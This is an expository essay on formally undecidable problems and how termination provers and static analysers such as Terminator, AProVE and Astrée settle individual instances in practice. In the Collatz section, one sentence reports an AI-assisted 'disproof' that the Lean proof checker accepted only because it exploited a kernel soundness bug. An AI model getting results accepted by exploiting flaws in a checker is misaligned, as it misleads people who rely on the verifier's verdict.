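# How Formally Undecidable Problems Are Routinely Solved in Practice

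## What does undecidability rule out, and what does it leave open?

In computability theory, which studies what algorithms can do, a decision problem is an infinite class of yes-or-no questions of the same form. For example, "Does this computer program ever stop?" is a decision problem with one question, or *instance*, for each program. A decision problem is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Logicians found the first examples in the 1930s, and *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) surveys later ones from group theory, number theory, matrix algebra and the tiling of the plane.

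Engineers and mathematicians nevertheless settle instances of these classes every day. They prove that particular programs stop, equations have no solutions, or software never crashes. These proofs do not contradict the theorems, which show that no single algorithm can decide every instance of a class but do not rule out settling any given instance.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Proving that no algorithm can solve a problem requires an exact definition of an algorithm. Turing (1936) arrived at one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by comparing a person calculating on paper to a very simple machine. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table specifies which symbol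 the machine writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. Modern definitions add a special state in which the machine halts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example of a machine with two states. The machine alternates between them, writing 0 in one and 1 in the other, and moves right after each symbol. It writes 010101… forever when started on a blank tape.

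A Turing machine has an endless tape and unlimited time. These idealisations make negative results stronger, because if no Turing machine can do a task, the reason is not a lack of memory or time. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which is the claim that any procedure that works by fixed rules can be carried out by some Turing machine. "Algorithm", "program" and "Turing machine" are therefore interchangeable here. Turing showed how to write a machine's table of rules as a single number, and designed a universal machine that imitates any machine from its description. Programs can therefore be inputs to other programs.

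The halting problem is the class of questions "does program *p*, run on input *x*, eventually stop?" *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof of undecidability in a paragraph. The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a program H answers every instance. Given any *p* and *x*, it stops after finite time and correctly outputs "halts" or "does not halt".
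2. Write a new program *q* with H as a subroutine. Given a program *p*, *q* uses H to find out whether *p* halts when its input is *p*'s own text.
3. If H outputs "halts", *q* enters an endless loop. If H outputs "does not halt", *q* stops at once.
4. Run *q* on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, *q* loops. If H outputs "does not halt", *q* stops. H is wrong either way, which contradicts step 1.

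Anyone who had H could write the rest of *q* in a few lines, so H is the only part that can be at fault, and therefore H does not exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each program and a column for each input, *q* differs from every program on the diagonal, where the program's row meets the column for its own text.

Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in it, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no algorithm can tell which machines print infinitely many digits. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential halting argument in 1952, and the phrase "halting problem" appears in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because the paper also considers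 whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, and that problem translates easily into the halting problem.

### Rice's theorem and semi-decidability

Undecidability extends beyond the halting problem. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved a result now usually stated as "every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable." A property is non-trivial as long as some programs have it and others lack it.

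Suppose, for instance, that a checker could recognise the programs that output 7 on every input. We could then find out whether program *a* halts on input *i* by writing a new program that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then outputs 7. The new program has the property exactly when *a* halts on *i*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Changing the new program's last line gives the same proof for other properties. (If programs that never halt have the property, the argument is applied to its opposite.) The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an even number of loops, or about a fixed number of steps, such as whether it stops within ten.

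Whether a program halts on a given input can be undecidable even if the program doesn't refer to itself. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) comes with a short C program that takes a polynomial with integer coefficients and tries combinations of natural numbers until the polynomial equals zero. The program stops if and only if such a combination exists. No algorithm can decide this for all polynomials, so no analyser can correctly predict for every polynomial whether the program stops.

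Halting is, however, *semi-decidable*, which means that some algorithm confirms every "yes" instance in finite time but may run for ever on a "no" instance. The algorithm runs the program and waits for it to stop. Poonen describes a version that covers all programs together. In round N, it takes programs 1 to N, lets each one run for N steps, and lists any that stop within that time. Every halting program is eventually listed. A program still missing after a billion rounds may run for ever, or may stop in the next round. No algorithm can confirm every "no" instance in finite time, because running it alongside the first algorithm would decide halting, as one of the two would always succeed.

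Hao Wang hoped that such a pair of searches would also decide whether copies of a given finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover the plane so that touching edges match. One search looks for a repeating pattern that works, and the other looks for a finite square that the tiles cannot fill. Wang conjectured in 1961 that one of the two always succeeds. Robert Berger later proved the problem undecidable, so some sets of tiles must cover the plane but never in a repeating pattern, and on those sets both searches run for ever. Wang's method still gives the right answer on every other set.

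Deciding whether a program stops on *every* input is harder still. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks such questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" must alternate in front of a mechanically checkable condition. Halting on one input takes a single "there is", because it means that there is a step by which the program has stopped. Halting on all inputs takes two layers, because it means that for every input there is such a step. Even an imaginary device that answered every question about halting on a single input would not be enough to decide halting on all inputs, and neither the "yes" nor the "no" instances of this harder problem are semi-decidable. Termination provers, the tools that try to prove that programs always stop, commonly take it on.

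### One method, infinitely many instances

It is sometimes possible to tell whether a program will stop without running it. For example, it is easy to see from the table of the two-state machine above that the machine never halts. Programmers often take the halting theorem to mean that nobody can do this, but Hillel Wayne's explainer *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* rejects that reading.

No single instance can be undecidable. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" correctly answers whether this program stops, so a correct algorithm exists even if nobody knows which it is. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper with an appendix on undecidability, extends the point to any finite set of instances. For *n* instances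 there are 2ⁿ possible lists of yes-or-no answers. One of these lists is correct, and a program that reads its answers from it decides the set. Some lookup table therefore gives the correct halting answer for every program of under a million characters that takes no input.

Such a table doesn't help anyone who wants an answer, but the argument does show that the impossibility comes from requiring one method to cover infinitely many instances. Undecidability implies nothing about how hard a given instance is.

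### Correct answers or "unknown"

No program can answer every halting question if it must always be correct, always finish and always answer "yes" or "no". A program can meet any two of these requirements. One that always prints "halts" finishes quickly with a definite answer but is often wrong. One that runs the program being tested and waits for it to halt is never wrong but may run forever. Most termination provers are designed to be correct and to stop within a time limit, so they can return "unknown".

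A tool is *sound* if its definite answers are always correct. It is *complete* if it finds an answer or proof of the relevant kind whenever one exists. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes everyday type systems, which compilers use to reject nonsensical code, as sound but incomplete. They reject a function that applies its argument to itself, even though the definition is harmless. Some designers of program analysers also relax soundness, and call a tool "soundy" if it is sound for most features of a language.

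The diagonal argument constructs a case where a sound tool must fail. Let T be a sound tool that always finishes, and let *q* be a program that takes a program *p* as input and uses T to check whether *p* halts when run on its own text. If T returns "halts", *q* loops forever; otherwise, *q* stops. Suppose *q* is run on its own text. If T returned "halts", *q* would loop, and if T returned "does not halt", *q* would stop, so both answers would be wrong. Since T is sound, it must return "unknown", and *q* then stops.

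So anyone who knows that T is sound knows the answer that T misses, and can add it as a special case. The improved tool is still sound and covers one more program, but it returns "unknown" on a new *q* built from it. A tool that made all these repairs automatically would have the same kind of gap. Every sound tool misses infinitely many instances, because if it missed only finitely many, adding their answers as special cases would produce a tool that decides the whole class.

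This limit is weak, because it guarantees that a tool will leave some programs undecided but not that anyone will care about those programs. The program *q*, which contains a copy of the tool, has no use except to defeat it. Soundness alone doesn't make a tool useful, since a tool that returned "unknown" to every question would be sound. A tool's usefulness in practice depends on how often it returns "unknown" on the programs people bring to it, which only experiment can show.

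Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, drew this conclusion in a 2011 editorial, "Solving the Unsolvable". An article on new methods for proving termination prompted the editorial. Terminator, a tool built on these methods, had found subtle termination errors in Microsoft software. Vardi granted that unsolvability is a rigid barrier in theory but doubted how much it matters in practice, since "most real-life programs, if they terminate, do so for rather simple reasons". He wrote that it was time to give up "unsolvability phobia". He also claimed that a guarantee that the method itself always terminates would contradict the theorem, but this goes too far, because such a guarantee is possible if the method may return "unknown".

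The forum essay *The halting problem is overstated* offers a reason for Vardi's optimism. Programmers believe that their programs work, so they have at least an informal proof in mind, and a machine could in principle check it. That is plausible for most code, but the argument is not based on data. Programmers are sometimes wrong, and short programs can be hard to analyze. Vardi's own exception was the Collatz problem, which asks whether a loop of a few lines stops for every starting number. The loop halves the number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops at 1. Mathematicians had been trying to solve the problem for decades when Vardi wrote.

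### The finite-memory objection

Some programmers object that undecidability is irrelevant to real computers, which have finite memory. Mathematically, they are right. A deterministic machine with N possible configurations must, within N steps, either halt or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats forever. Halting is therefore decidable for any fixed computer. In the lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, Gregory Chaitin likewise acknowledges that we can learn whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year, and that the difficulty arises only when there is no time limit.

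The difficulty is the size of N. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² configurations, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. At a billion steps a second, a loop that counts through the values of a 64-bit number takes about 585 years. With a 128-bit number, it takes about 10²² years.

Even a cleverer checker must spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them, because the diagonal argument has a version with a time limit. Suppose that a checker could tell, in far fewer than a trillion steps, whether any given program halts within a trillion. If we build *q* around that checker and run *q* on its own text, *q* loops for ever when the checker outputs "yes" and stops long before the trillionth step when it outputs "no", so the checker is wrong either way.

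Finite memory can also make the answer worthless. The C program that searches for solutions of a polynomial equation uses a counter of unlimited size because, as *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* explains, a counter of fixed width would run out of values, so the search would stop whether or not the equation had a solution. Even on a finite machine, a useful tool has to find a short reason that covers all the configurations at once, as it would on an infinite one.

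### Undecidable classes and independent statements

Logicians also use "undecidable" in a different sense, for a single statement that a system of axioms neither proves nor refutes. Such a statement is called *independent* of the system. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, of 1931, concerns these statements. If a program can list the axioms of a consistent system, and the system is strong enough for elementary arithmetic, then some statement about whole numbers is independent of it.

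Because the halting problem is undecidable, any system of axioms that proves no false claims about halting must leave some instances independent. If the axioms settled every instance, an algorithm could decide the halting problem by generating all proofs one after another until it reached either "*p* halts on *x*" or its negation. Poonen notes that there must be infinitely many independent instances, since an algorithm could handle a finite number as special cases. All of them concern programs that never halt, because the record of a halting program's run would be a proof that it halts.

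But independence is relative to the axioms, so a stronger system may prove a statement that a weaker one can neither prove nor refute. Adding axioms still does not make an undecidable class of problems decidable.

An unprovable instance does not make its class undecidable either. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, found an example in quantum physics. A grid of interacting particles is frustration-free if a single state of the whole grid minimises the energy of every local interaction at once. The problem is to determine whether given interactions have this property on grids of every size. Shiraishi proved that for each fixed number of levels per particle, there is a cutoff size such that if the property holds on a grid of that size, it holds on all grids. A finite calculation therefore decides every instance, so the class is decidable.

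Yet no algorithm computes a valid cutoff from the number of levels. Shiraishi also used Wang's tiles to construct a particular set of interactions that encodes a Turing machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts and the system is frustration-free, but ZFC cannot prove this because, by Gödel's second theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency. Although ZFC proves that a cutoff exists for particles of that kind, it cannot prove that any particular number is large enough.

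## How can a program prove that another program always stops?

A termination prover looks for a quantity that falls each time a program goes round a loop but cannot fall for ever. Such a quantity is called a *ranking function*, and a loop that has one must stop. Turing proposed the method in 1949, thirteen years after his paper on undecidability.

Gasarch (2011), in *Proving Programs Terminate using Well-Founded Orderings, Ramsey’s Theorem, and Matrices*, gives a simple example. A loop runs as long as three whole numbers x, y and z are all positive. On each pass, the user chooses one number to increase by 1, and the other two decrease by 1. No single variable is guaranteed to fall on every pass, because the user can raise any of them, but the sum x + y + z always falls by 1. The sum cannot keep falling while all three numbers stay positive, so the loop stops whatever the user chooses.

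### Well-founded orders

A ranking function can take values of any kind, not just numbers, as long as their order is *well-founded*, which means that no sequence of values decreases forever. The natural numbers have such an order, but the positive fractions do not, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never stops decreasing.

Some loops need a richer order than that of the natural numbers. In this one, `input()` stands for any whole number that the user types:

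```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if input() = 1:
        x := x - 1
        y := input()
    else:
        y := y - 1
```

The first branch lowers x and resets y to whatever the user enters. The second lowers only y. If the loop starts with x = 2 and y = 1, the user can take the first branch, enter a million for y, and keep the loop going for another million passes. A ranking function with natural numbers as values would start at some fixed value, say 500, and fall by at least 1 on each pass, so the loop could make at most 500 passes. But the user can make the loop run longer than any limit fixed in advance, so no such function exists.

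The pair (x, y) works instead, with pairs in *lexicographic order*, the order of words in a dictionary. The pair with the smaller first component is lower, and the second components matter only if the first are equal, so (1, 1000000) is below (2, 1). The first branch lowers x, so it lowers the pair however large the new y is. The second branch keeps x the same and lowers y, which also lowers the pair. Since x is a positive whole number at the start of every pass, it can fall only finitely many times. After its last fall, every pass must lower y, which is also positive, so the loop eventually stops.

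Robert Floyd proved that a program always stops if it has a ranking function, which is a function from the program's states to a well-founded order that decreases at every step. The converse also holds, as Gasarch notes, although the order may be contrived. If a program always stops, we can call one state lower than another when the program can reach the first from the second. This order is well-founded because an endless descent would be an endless run. It doesn't directly help a prover, since showing that it is well-founded is the same problem as showing that the program stops. The difficulty is finding a ranking function that is simple enough to check.

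### Finding linear ranking functions

Suppose the first branch of the loop above raises y by 1 instead of resetting it. The loop then has a ranking function with natural numbers as values, and a computer can find it by solving inequalities. Let the function be ax + by, with a and b unknown. The first branch changes it by −a + b and the second by −b. Both changes must be −1 or less, so b must be at least 1 and a must be at least b + 1. The smallest whole-number solution is a = 2 and b = 1, which gives 2x + y. While the loop runs, x and y are both at least 1, so 2x + y also has a lower limit of 3.

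The last step is an example of Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a system of them has a solution, then any other linear inequality that follows from the system can be derived by multiplying the given inequalities by non-negative numbers, adding them and perhaps weakening the constant. Here, twice "x ≥ 1" plus once "y ≥ 1" gives "2x + y ≥ 3". The lemma is useful because it replaces the task of checking that a ranking function falls for infinitely many values of the variables with a search for a short list of multipliers.

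In 2004 Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko used the lemma to find linear ranking functions for loops with a single path through the body, where linear inequalities relate the old values of the variables to the new ones. Their method turns the search into one system of linear inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. For variables that range over the rational numbers, it finds a linear ranking function whenever one exists. If none exists, the loop may still stop for a more complicated reason. Other tools pass such constraints to an SMT solver, and some newer ones train neural networks to guess candidate ranking functions.

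Many ranking functions work only because of something that happened before the loop. If a loop lowers x by y on each pass, x is a ranking function only if y is always positive, so the prover also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the start of the loop. Multiplying variables together causes a different problem because it takes the program outside linear arithmetic. A prover can treat `x := y * z` as if the user had typed the new value of x. This is sound, since the user might have typed the real product, but it discards information, so the prover answers "unknown" more often.

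### Joining partial arguments

A single ranking function for a large program is usually hard to find, so many provers collect several simple functions, each of which decreases on only some passes. For the loop that resets y, the functions x and y are enough, and the prover does not need to work out that x should come first. It needs to show that for any two passes, x or y is lower at the later one. If the first branch ran at least once in between, x is lower, because nothing in the loop raises x. If only the second branch ran, y is lower. Podelski and Rybalchenko called a statement like this, which relates every earlier state to every later one, a *transition invariant*.

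Ramsey's theorem implies that the loop must then stop. If it ran for ever, we could number its passes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and colour each pair of passes red if x is lower at the later pass and blue if not, in which case y must be lower. The theorem states that if every pair of natural numbers is given one of finitely many colours, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. If that colour is red, x falls from each pass in the set to the next for ever while remaining positive, which is impossible. The same goes for y if the colour is blue. Gasarch proves that this works with any finite number of partial ranking functions, and points out that a weaker version of Ramsey's theorem is enough.

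Checking only neighbouring passes would not be enough. Suppose one branch of a loop lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, while the other does the reverse. Every pass lowers one of the two variables. But a run that starts from (5, 5) and alternates between the branches goes to (4, 6), back to (5, 5), and so on forever. After two passes, neither variable is lower than it was. Partial arguments are thus harder to check than a single ranking function, though easier to find.

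### Terminator and the Windows drivers

In 2006, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko showed in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* that their prover, Terminator, could carry out this harder check on industrial code.

1. Start with an empty list of partial ranking functions.
2. Check whether, between any two visits to the same point in a loop, at least one function on the list has fallen. If so, the loop always stops.
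3. If not, the check produces a counterexample, which consists of a path to the loop and a cycle round it on which no function on the list falls.
4. Look for a ranking function for that cycle alone. If there is one, the program cannot repeat the cycle for ever, so add the function to the list and go back to step 2. If the search fails, report the cycle as a possible bug.

On the loop that resets y, the first check fails because the list is empty. Suppose the counterexample is a pass through the first branch. That pass decreases x, so x goes on the list. The second check fails on a pass through the second branch, which leaves x unchanged, so y goes on the list too. The third check succeeds.

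For the check, Terminator rewrites the program to copy x and y into two extra variables at the start of an arbitrarily chosen pass. On every later pass, the new version compares the current values with the copies and jumps to a line marked as an error if neither x nor y has fallen. Terminator then runs a safety checker, a tool that tries to prove that a program never reaches a given line. Since the choice of pass is arbitrary, a proof covers every pair of passes. Whether a program can reach a line is also undecidable, but it is semi-decidable, unlike termination on all inputs. These checks took up almost all of Terminator's running time.

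Cook and colleagues tested Terminator on 23 device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware. Microsoft already used these drivers to test another verification tool. Each driver contained between five and ten routines that Windows calls and that must always return. The tests replaced Windows with a model of the operating system that could call any of these routines. The drivers ranged from 1,000 to 35,000 lines and had 672 points in total at which Terminator needed a termination argument.

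Terminator reported 73 possible bugs, so it proved termination for at least 599 of the 672 points, or 89%. Windows developers confirmed eight of the bugs, and the other 65 reports were false alarms. Seven drivers produced no reports, seven had at least one real bug, and the remaining nine had only false alarms. The median running time was just over four minutes, but three drivers took more than 30 hours each, including one with only 5,500 lines.

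One of the real bugs was in a driver for serial ports. A loop requested one byte at a time from a second driver until it had filled a buffer. If the second driver reported success but delivered nothing, the byte count stayed the same, and the loop could run forever and leave the computer's serial devices unresponsive. Terminator's counterexample was a path of 2,531 steps, which a programmer would be unlikely to find by reading the code.

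Most of the false alarms came from loops that go through a linked list, a chain of records each containing the address of the next. The natural ranking function is the number of records left, but no variable in the program holds that number. Terminator avoided this problem with the operating system's own queues and stacks because the model of Windows tracked their sizes as ordinary numbers. Other false alarms came from operations on individual bits, which Terminator handled only approximately. Cook and colleagues thought a driver's developer would easily recognise most of these false alarms. Only about one report in nine was correct, so the experiment is better evidence that Terminator can prove termination than that it is a convenient way to find bugs.

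The limited size of machine integers complicates such proofs. Suppose a loop adds 1 to a counter as long as the counter is at most 255. With mathematical integers, the loop stops. If the counter has eight bits, it goes from 255 back to 0, and the loop never stops. A prover has to model this wraparound for its proofs to hold for the program that actually runs.

### Proving that a program runs for ever

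A failed search for a ranking function does not show that a program can run forever. To prove that it can, tools look for a *recurrence set*, which is a set of states where the program can reach at least one of them, and from each of them some step leads to a state in the set. A run that reaches the set can therefore stay in it forever.

For the loop that alternates between (5, 5) and (4, 6), those two states form a recurrence set. Other recurrence sets are infinite. For a loop that adds y to x as long as x is positive, the states with x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0 form a recurrence set, because x + y is at least 1 and y does not change. If y is 1, x grows forever and the program never returns to an earlier state, so a tool that only looked for repeated states would miss this case. In the serial-port driver bug, the states where the buffer is not yet full form a recurrence set, because in any of them the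 second driver may deliver nothing, which leaves the buffer not full.

In 2008 Ashutosh Gupta and colleagues showed how to search for recurrence sets by constraint solving. Their tool describes a set by linear inequalities with unknown coefficients and uses Farkas' lemma to express the condition that the program can stay inside it. The resulting constraints contain products of unknowns, so they are harder to solve than those for a linear ranking function.

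A prover can run this search alongside the search for a ranking function and return "unknown" if both fail. Any such pair of searches will fail on some programs, because termination on all inputs is undecidable.

### Recursive programs and rewriting

*Size-change termination*, which Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram introduced in 2001, suits programs whose functions call themselves. For each call, the tool records only which new arguments are smaller than, or no larger than, which old ones. Gasarch presents a later version by Ben-Amram that stores the changes in a matrix. The entry in row x and column y is the new y minus the old x, or ∞ if the difference is unknown. For the loop that resets y, the first branch's matrix has −1 for x on the diagonal and ∞ everywhere else. The second branch's matrix has 0 for x and −1 for y on the diagonal, and ∞ elsewhere. To combine two passes,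 the tool multiplies their matrices, but with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of addition. If every possible product has a negative number on its diagonal, some variable falls over every sequence of passes, so the loop must stop, by the argument from Ramsey's theorem. Here, any product that includes the first matrix has a negative entry for x, and any other product has one for y. The original version records only "smaller" and "no larger", so there are finitely many possible records and a program can compute all the products. If the test fails, the answer is "unknown", because the records leave out most of what the program does.

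*Dependency pairs*, which Thomas Arts and Jürgen Giesl developed around 2000, apply to term rewriting systems, which are programs made of rules for replacing one expression with another. For example, a rule that computes a quotient by repeated subtraction replaces quot(n + 1, m + 1) with 1 + quot(n − m, m + 1). Older methods compared the whole left side with the whole right side, and often failed because the right side looked more complicated. A dependency pair consists of the left side and a single function call on the right, here quot(n + 1, m + 1) and quot(n − m, m + 1). The first argument falls from n + 1 to at most n, so this call cannot repeat forever. Arts and Giesl proved that a system always stops if and only if it has no infinite chain of such pairs. A prover can therefore split the pairs into groups and find a different ranking function for each. AProVE, a prover from RWTH Aachen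 University, uses this technique for rewriting systems, and also analyses programs in languages such as C and Java by translating them into simpler rules. *(Update) New Version is Available!* (Kassing, 2026) announced a version of AProVE for that year's termination competition that can decide, for certain classes of rewriting systems that make random choices, whether they stop with probability 1.

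### Loops whose termination is decidable

For some restricted classes of loops, an algorithm can always decide termination, without ever returning "unknown". In 2004 Ashish Tiwari found such an algorithm for loops with a single path through the body, in which the conditions are linear inequalities and each pass replaces the variables with fixed linear combinations of their old values, plus constants. A matrix describes this update, and after many passes the directions that the matrix stretches most dominate the values of the variables. If the matrix reverses or rotates such a direction, the quantity in the loop's condition keeps changing sign, so the condition eventually fails and the loop stops. Only directions that the matrix multiplies by a positive number can keep the loop going for ever, and the algorithm can find them using algebra.

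Tiwari's algorithm assumes that the variables are real numbers. Programs with integer variables need a separate argument, because a loop may run for ever from some starting point with irrational coordinates and yet stop from every whole-number one. Mark Braverman extended the result in 2006 to rational variables, and to integer variables if the conditions and updates contain no constants. Mehran Hosseini, Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell removed this restriction in 2019. At the time, nobody knew how to decide whether such a loop stops from one *given* starting point, which was a long-standing open problem in number theory. Deciding whether it stops from every starting point turned out to be easier, because the algorithm can look for a convenient one from which the loop runs for ever and can ignore the difficult ones. For programs in general, it is harder to decide whether a program stops from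 every starting point than from a given one.

These classes are narrow. If loops can apply different linear updates depending on the values of their variables, they can simulate any Turing machine, so termination is undecidable again.

### The Collatz loop

The Collatz loop has one variable, n, and two linear updates: n/2 for even n and 3n + 1 for odd n. As of early December 2026, nobody had proved that it stops for every positive starting number or found one for which it doesn't. In a Mastodon post on 1 December, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that this may be the hardest open conjecture among those that are simplest to explain. In July, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" that the proof checker Lean accepted. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, according to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.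 Lean (2026) released a corrected version on 28 July.

The standard methods fail here. When n is odd, 3n + 1 is even, so the next pass halves it, and we can merge the two passes into one that replaces n by (3n + 1)/2. A linear ranking function an + b cannot work, because if a is positive, the function rises when n is odd, and if a is zero or negative, it does not fall when n is even.

Looking at several passes together does not help either, because however many a prover combines, some starting numbers rise on all of them. Each merged pass from an odd number n multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, so a run that starts at 2ᵏ − 1 rises k times in a row and reaches 3ᵏ − 1. From 7, for example, it goes to 11, 17 and 26.

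Terminator's strategy runs into a related difficulty. Simple algebra can determine whether a positive number can repeat a given pattern of odd and even passes forever. But there are infinitely many patterns, and nobody has found a finite list of partial ranking functions that covers them all.

The evidence that the loop always stops is nevertheless strong. Each odd number is multiplied by 3 and then halved twice on average, so a typical run shrinks by about a quarter for each odd number it visits. *Up or down by half* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports that computers have checked every starting number below 2⁷¹, and that Terence Tao proved that almost all runs reach values that are almost bounded. ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics produced by AI agents, carries a September 2026 result by Lech Mazur, with a proof checked in Lean, that at least some fixed positive fraction of the numbers below any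 sufficiently large limit reach 1 within about 10.46 times the natural logarithm of the starting number of steps. A termination proof, however, must cover every run, and none of these results excludes a rare exception.

John Conway, and later Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon, proved that natural questions about generalised Collatz loops are undecidable. These loops apply different linear updates to n depending on its remainder when divided by a fixed number. The results apply to the class as a whole and leave open how hard the original Collatz loop is. Emre Yolcu, Scott Aaronson and Marijn Heule wrote several close variants of the original loop as rewriting systems, and automatic provers showed that these systems always stop.

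In *Up or down at every integer*, Vasilyev (2026) measured how much of the loop has to change before a proof becomes possible. If every number n that leaves a remainder of 9 or 15 when divided by 16 goes down to (n + 1)/2 instead of up to (3n + 1)/2, a finite calculation proves that every run reaches 1. This changes the rule for an eighth of all whole numbers. A more careful choice, based on remainders after division by 512, reduces the proportion to 4.3%. Vasilyev does not know whether it can be made arbitrarily small.

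## How do static analysers cover every possible run?

A static analyser draws conclusions about a program from its text, without running it. Many try to prove that an error such as division by zero can never happen. Testing cannot prove this if there are too many inputs to try, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can settle the question for all programs. But an analyser can cover every run of a given program if it finds a description that includes every state the program can reach and is simple enough to check.

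Loops make it difficult to cover every run, because a run can go round them any number of times. The usual solution, which termination provers also use, is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. The proof is by induction: the invariant is true when the program first reaches the loop, and if it is true at the start of one pass, it is true at the start of the next. These two checks cover runs of any length. Researchers use the same idea to prove that particular Turing machines never halt.

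### Abstract interpretation

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced *abstract interpretation*, a general method for finding invariants. It replaces the exact set of states that a program can reach with a larger but simpler set. For example, if a variable can be 0, 3 or 7, an analyser might store only the interval [0, 7]. The interval includes values that never occur, such as 5, but storing it takes only two numbers, however many values it covers.

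The analyser then carries out the program's instructions on intervals. Adding 1 to [0, 7] gives [1, 8], and the test "x < 5" cuts [0, 7] down to [0, 4]. Where two branches meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains both results. It repeats each loop until the interval stops changing, and that interval is a loop invariant. The method is sound because every step keeps all the values that can occur, so if no value in the interval causes an error, no run of the program causes one.

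This loop counts to 100:

```
i := 0
while i < 100:
    i := i + 1
```

The analyser starts with [0, 0] and finds [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on up to [0, 100], where it stops. Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, counts 101 steps for a loop like this. Analysing a loop that counts to a billion would take a billion steps, and if nothing limited the counter, the analysis would never end.

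The Cousots' solution was *widening*, which guesses a large interval early, followed by *narrowing*, which trims the guess:

1. On entry, i is 0, so the interval is [0, 0].
2. After one pass, i is 1, and the interval that covers both values is [0, 1]. The upper bound has risen, so widening replaces it with infinity, which gives [0, ∞].
3. The analyser tests this guess. The loop condition cuts [0, ∞] to [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and including the initial value gives [0, 100]. This lies inside [0, ∞], so the guess is an invariant.
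4. Narrowing replaces the infinite bound with the 100 from step 3. Another round starting from [0, 100] gives [0, 100] again, so the analyser stops.

Narrowing is safe because every value of i at the start of the loop is either the initial value or the result of one pass through the loop from an earlier value. If the analyser starts from an invariant and applies one more round, the result therefore still includes every value that can occur. The narrowed range goes no higher than 100, and the program leaves the loop only when i is at least 100, so the analyser can conclude that i is exactly 100 on exit.

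Widening makes the analysis finish, but it can miss invariants. Suppose the condition is "i ≠ 100" instead of "i < 100". The program behaves the same way, but the analyser cannot remove 100 from the middle of the interval [0, ∞], so the upper bound stays infinite and narrowing cannot lower it. The slower method without widening would still find [0, 100]. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, describes this kind of brittleness, where an analysis succeeds or fails because of seemingly unimportant details. A common remedy is to make widening try a list of thresholds before infinity. If 100 is on the list, the analyser finds the bound again.

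### False alarms

Intervals also lose information about how variables are related. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and the program continues:

```
y := x
z := 1 / (x - y + 1)
```

The division is safe because x − y is always 0. But the analyser has stored only that x and y are each in [0, 10], so it calculates that x − y is between 0 − 10 and 10 − 0. This puts the divisor in [−9, 11], which contains 0, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero. This is a *false alarm*, a report of an error that no run can cause. A sound analyser proves safety when it raises no alarm, but an alarm means only that safety is unknown.

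A relational domain removes this alarm by storing facts about several variables together. The octagon domain, for instance, stores bounds on the sum and difference of each pair of variables. After `y := x`, the domain stores 0 ≤ x − y ≤ 0, so the divisor is exactly 1. Polyhedra are more expressive and can represent any set of linear inequalities.

The extra precision takes a lot of computation. A program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million pairs, so an analyser cannot track them all and has to select small groups of variables whose values are likely to be related, such as those that appear in the same assignment.

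### Astrée and the Airbus software

Astrée, an analyser from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, tries to prove that C programs have no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero, numbers too large for their type, or accesses outside an array. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007, first presented in 2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe how they built it for one family of control programs. Each program repeats one large loop that reads sensors, computes outputs and waits for the next clock tick. The programs do not use recursion or allocate memory while running, which makes them much easier to analyse than most C code.

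False alarms were the main problem. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that if an analyser failed to clear 5% of the operations in a program of a few hundred thousand lines, checking those operations by hand would take several years of work. They began with a program of 132,000 lines that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so almost any alarm was likely to be false. An earlier version of the analyser gave 1,200 alarms. The team traced them to their causes and changed the analyser, often removing dozens or hundreds of alarms with a single change. In the end 11 were left, or 3 on some versions of the program.

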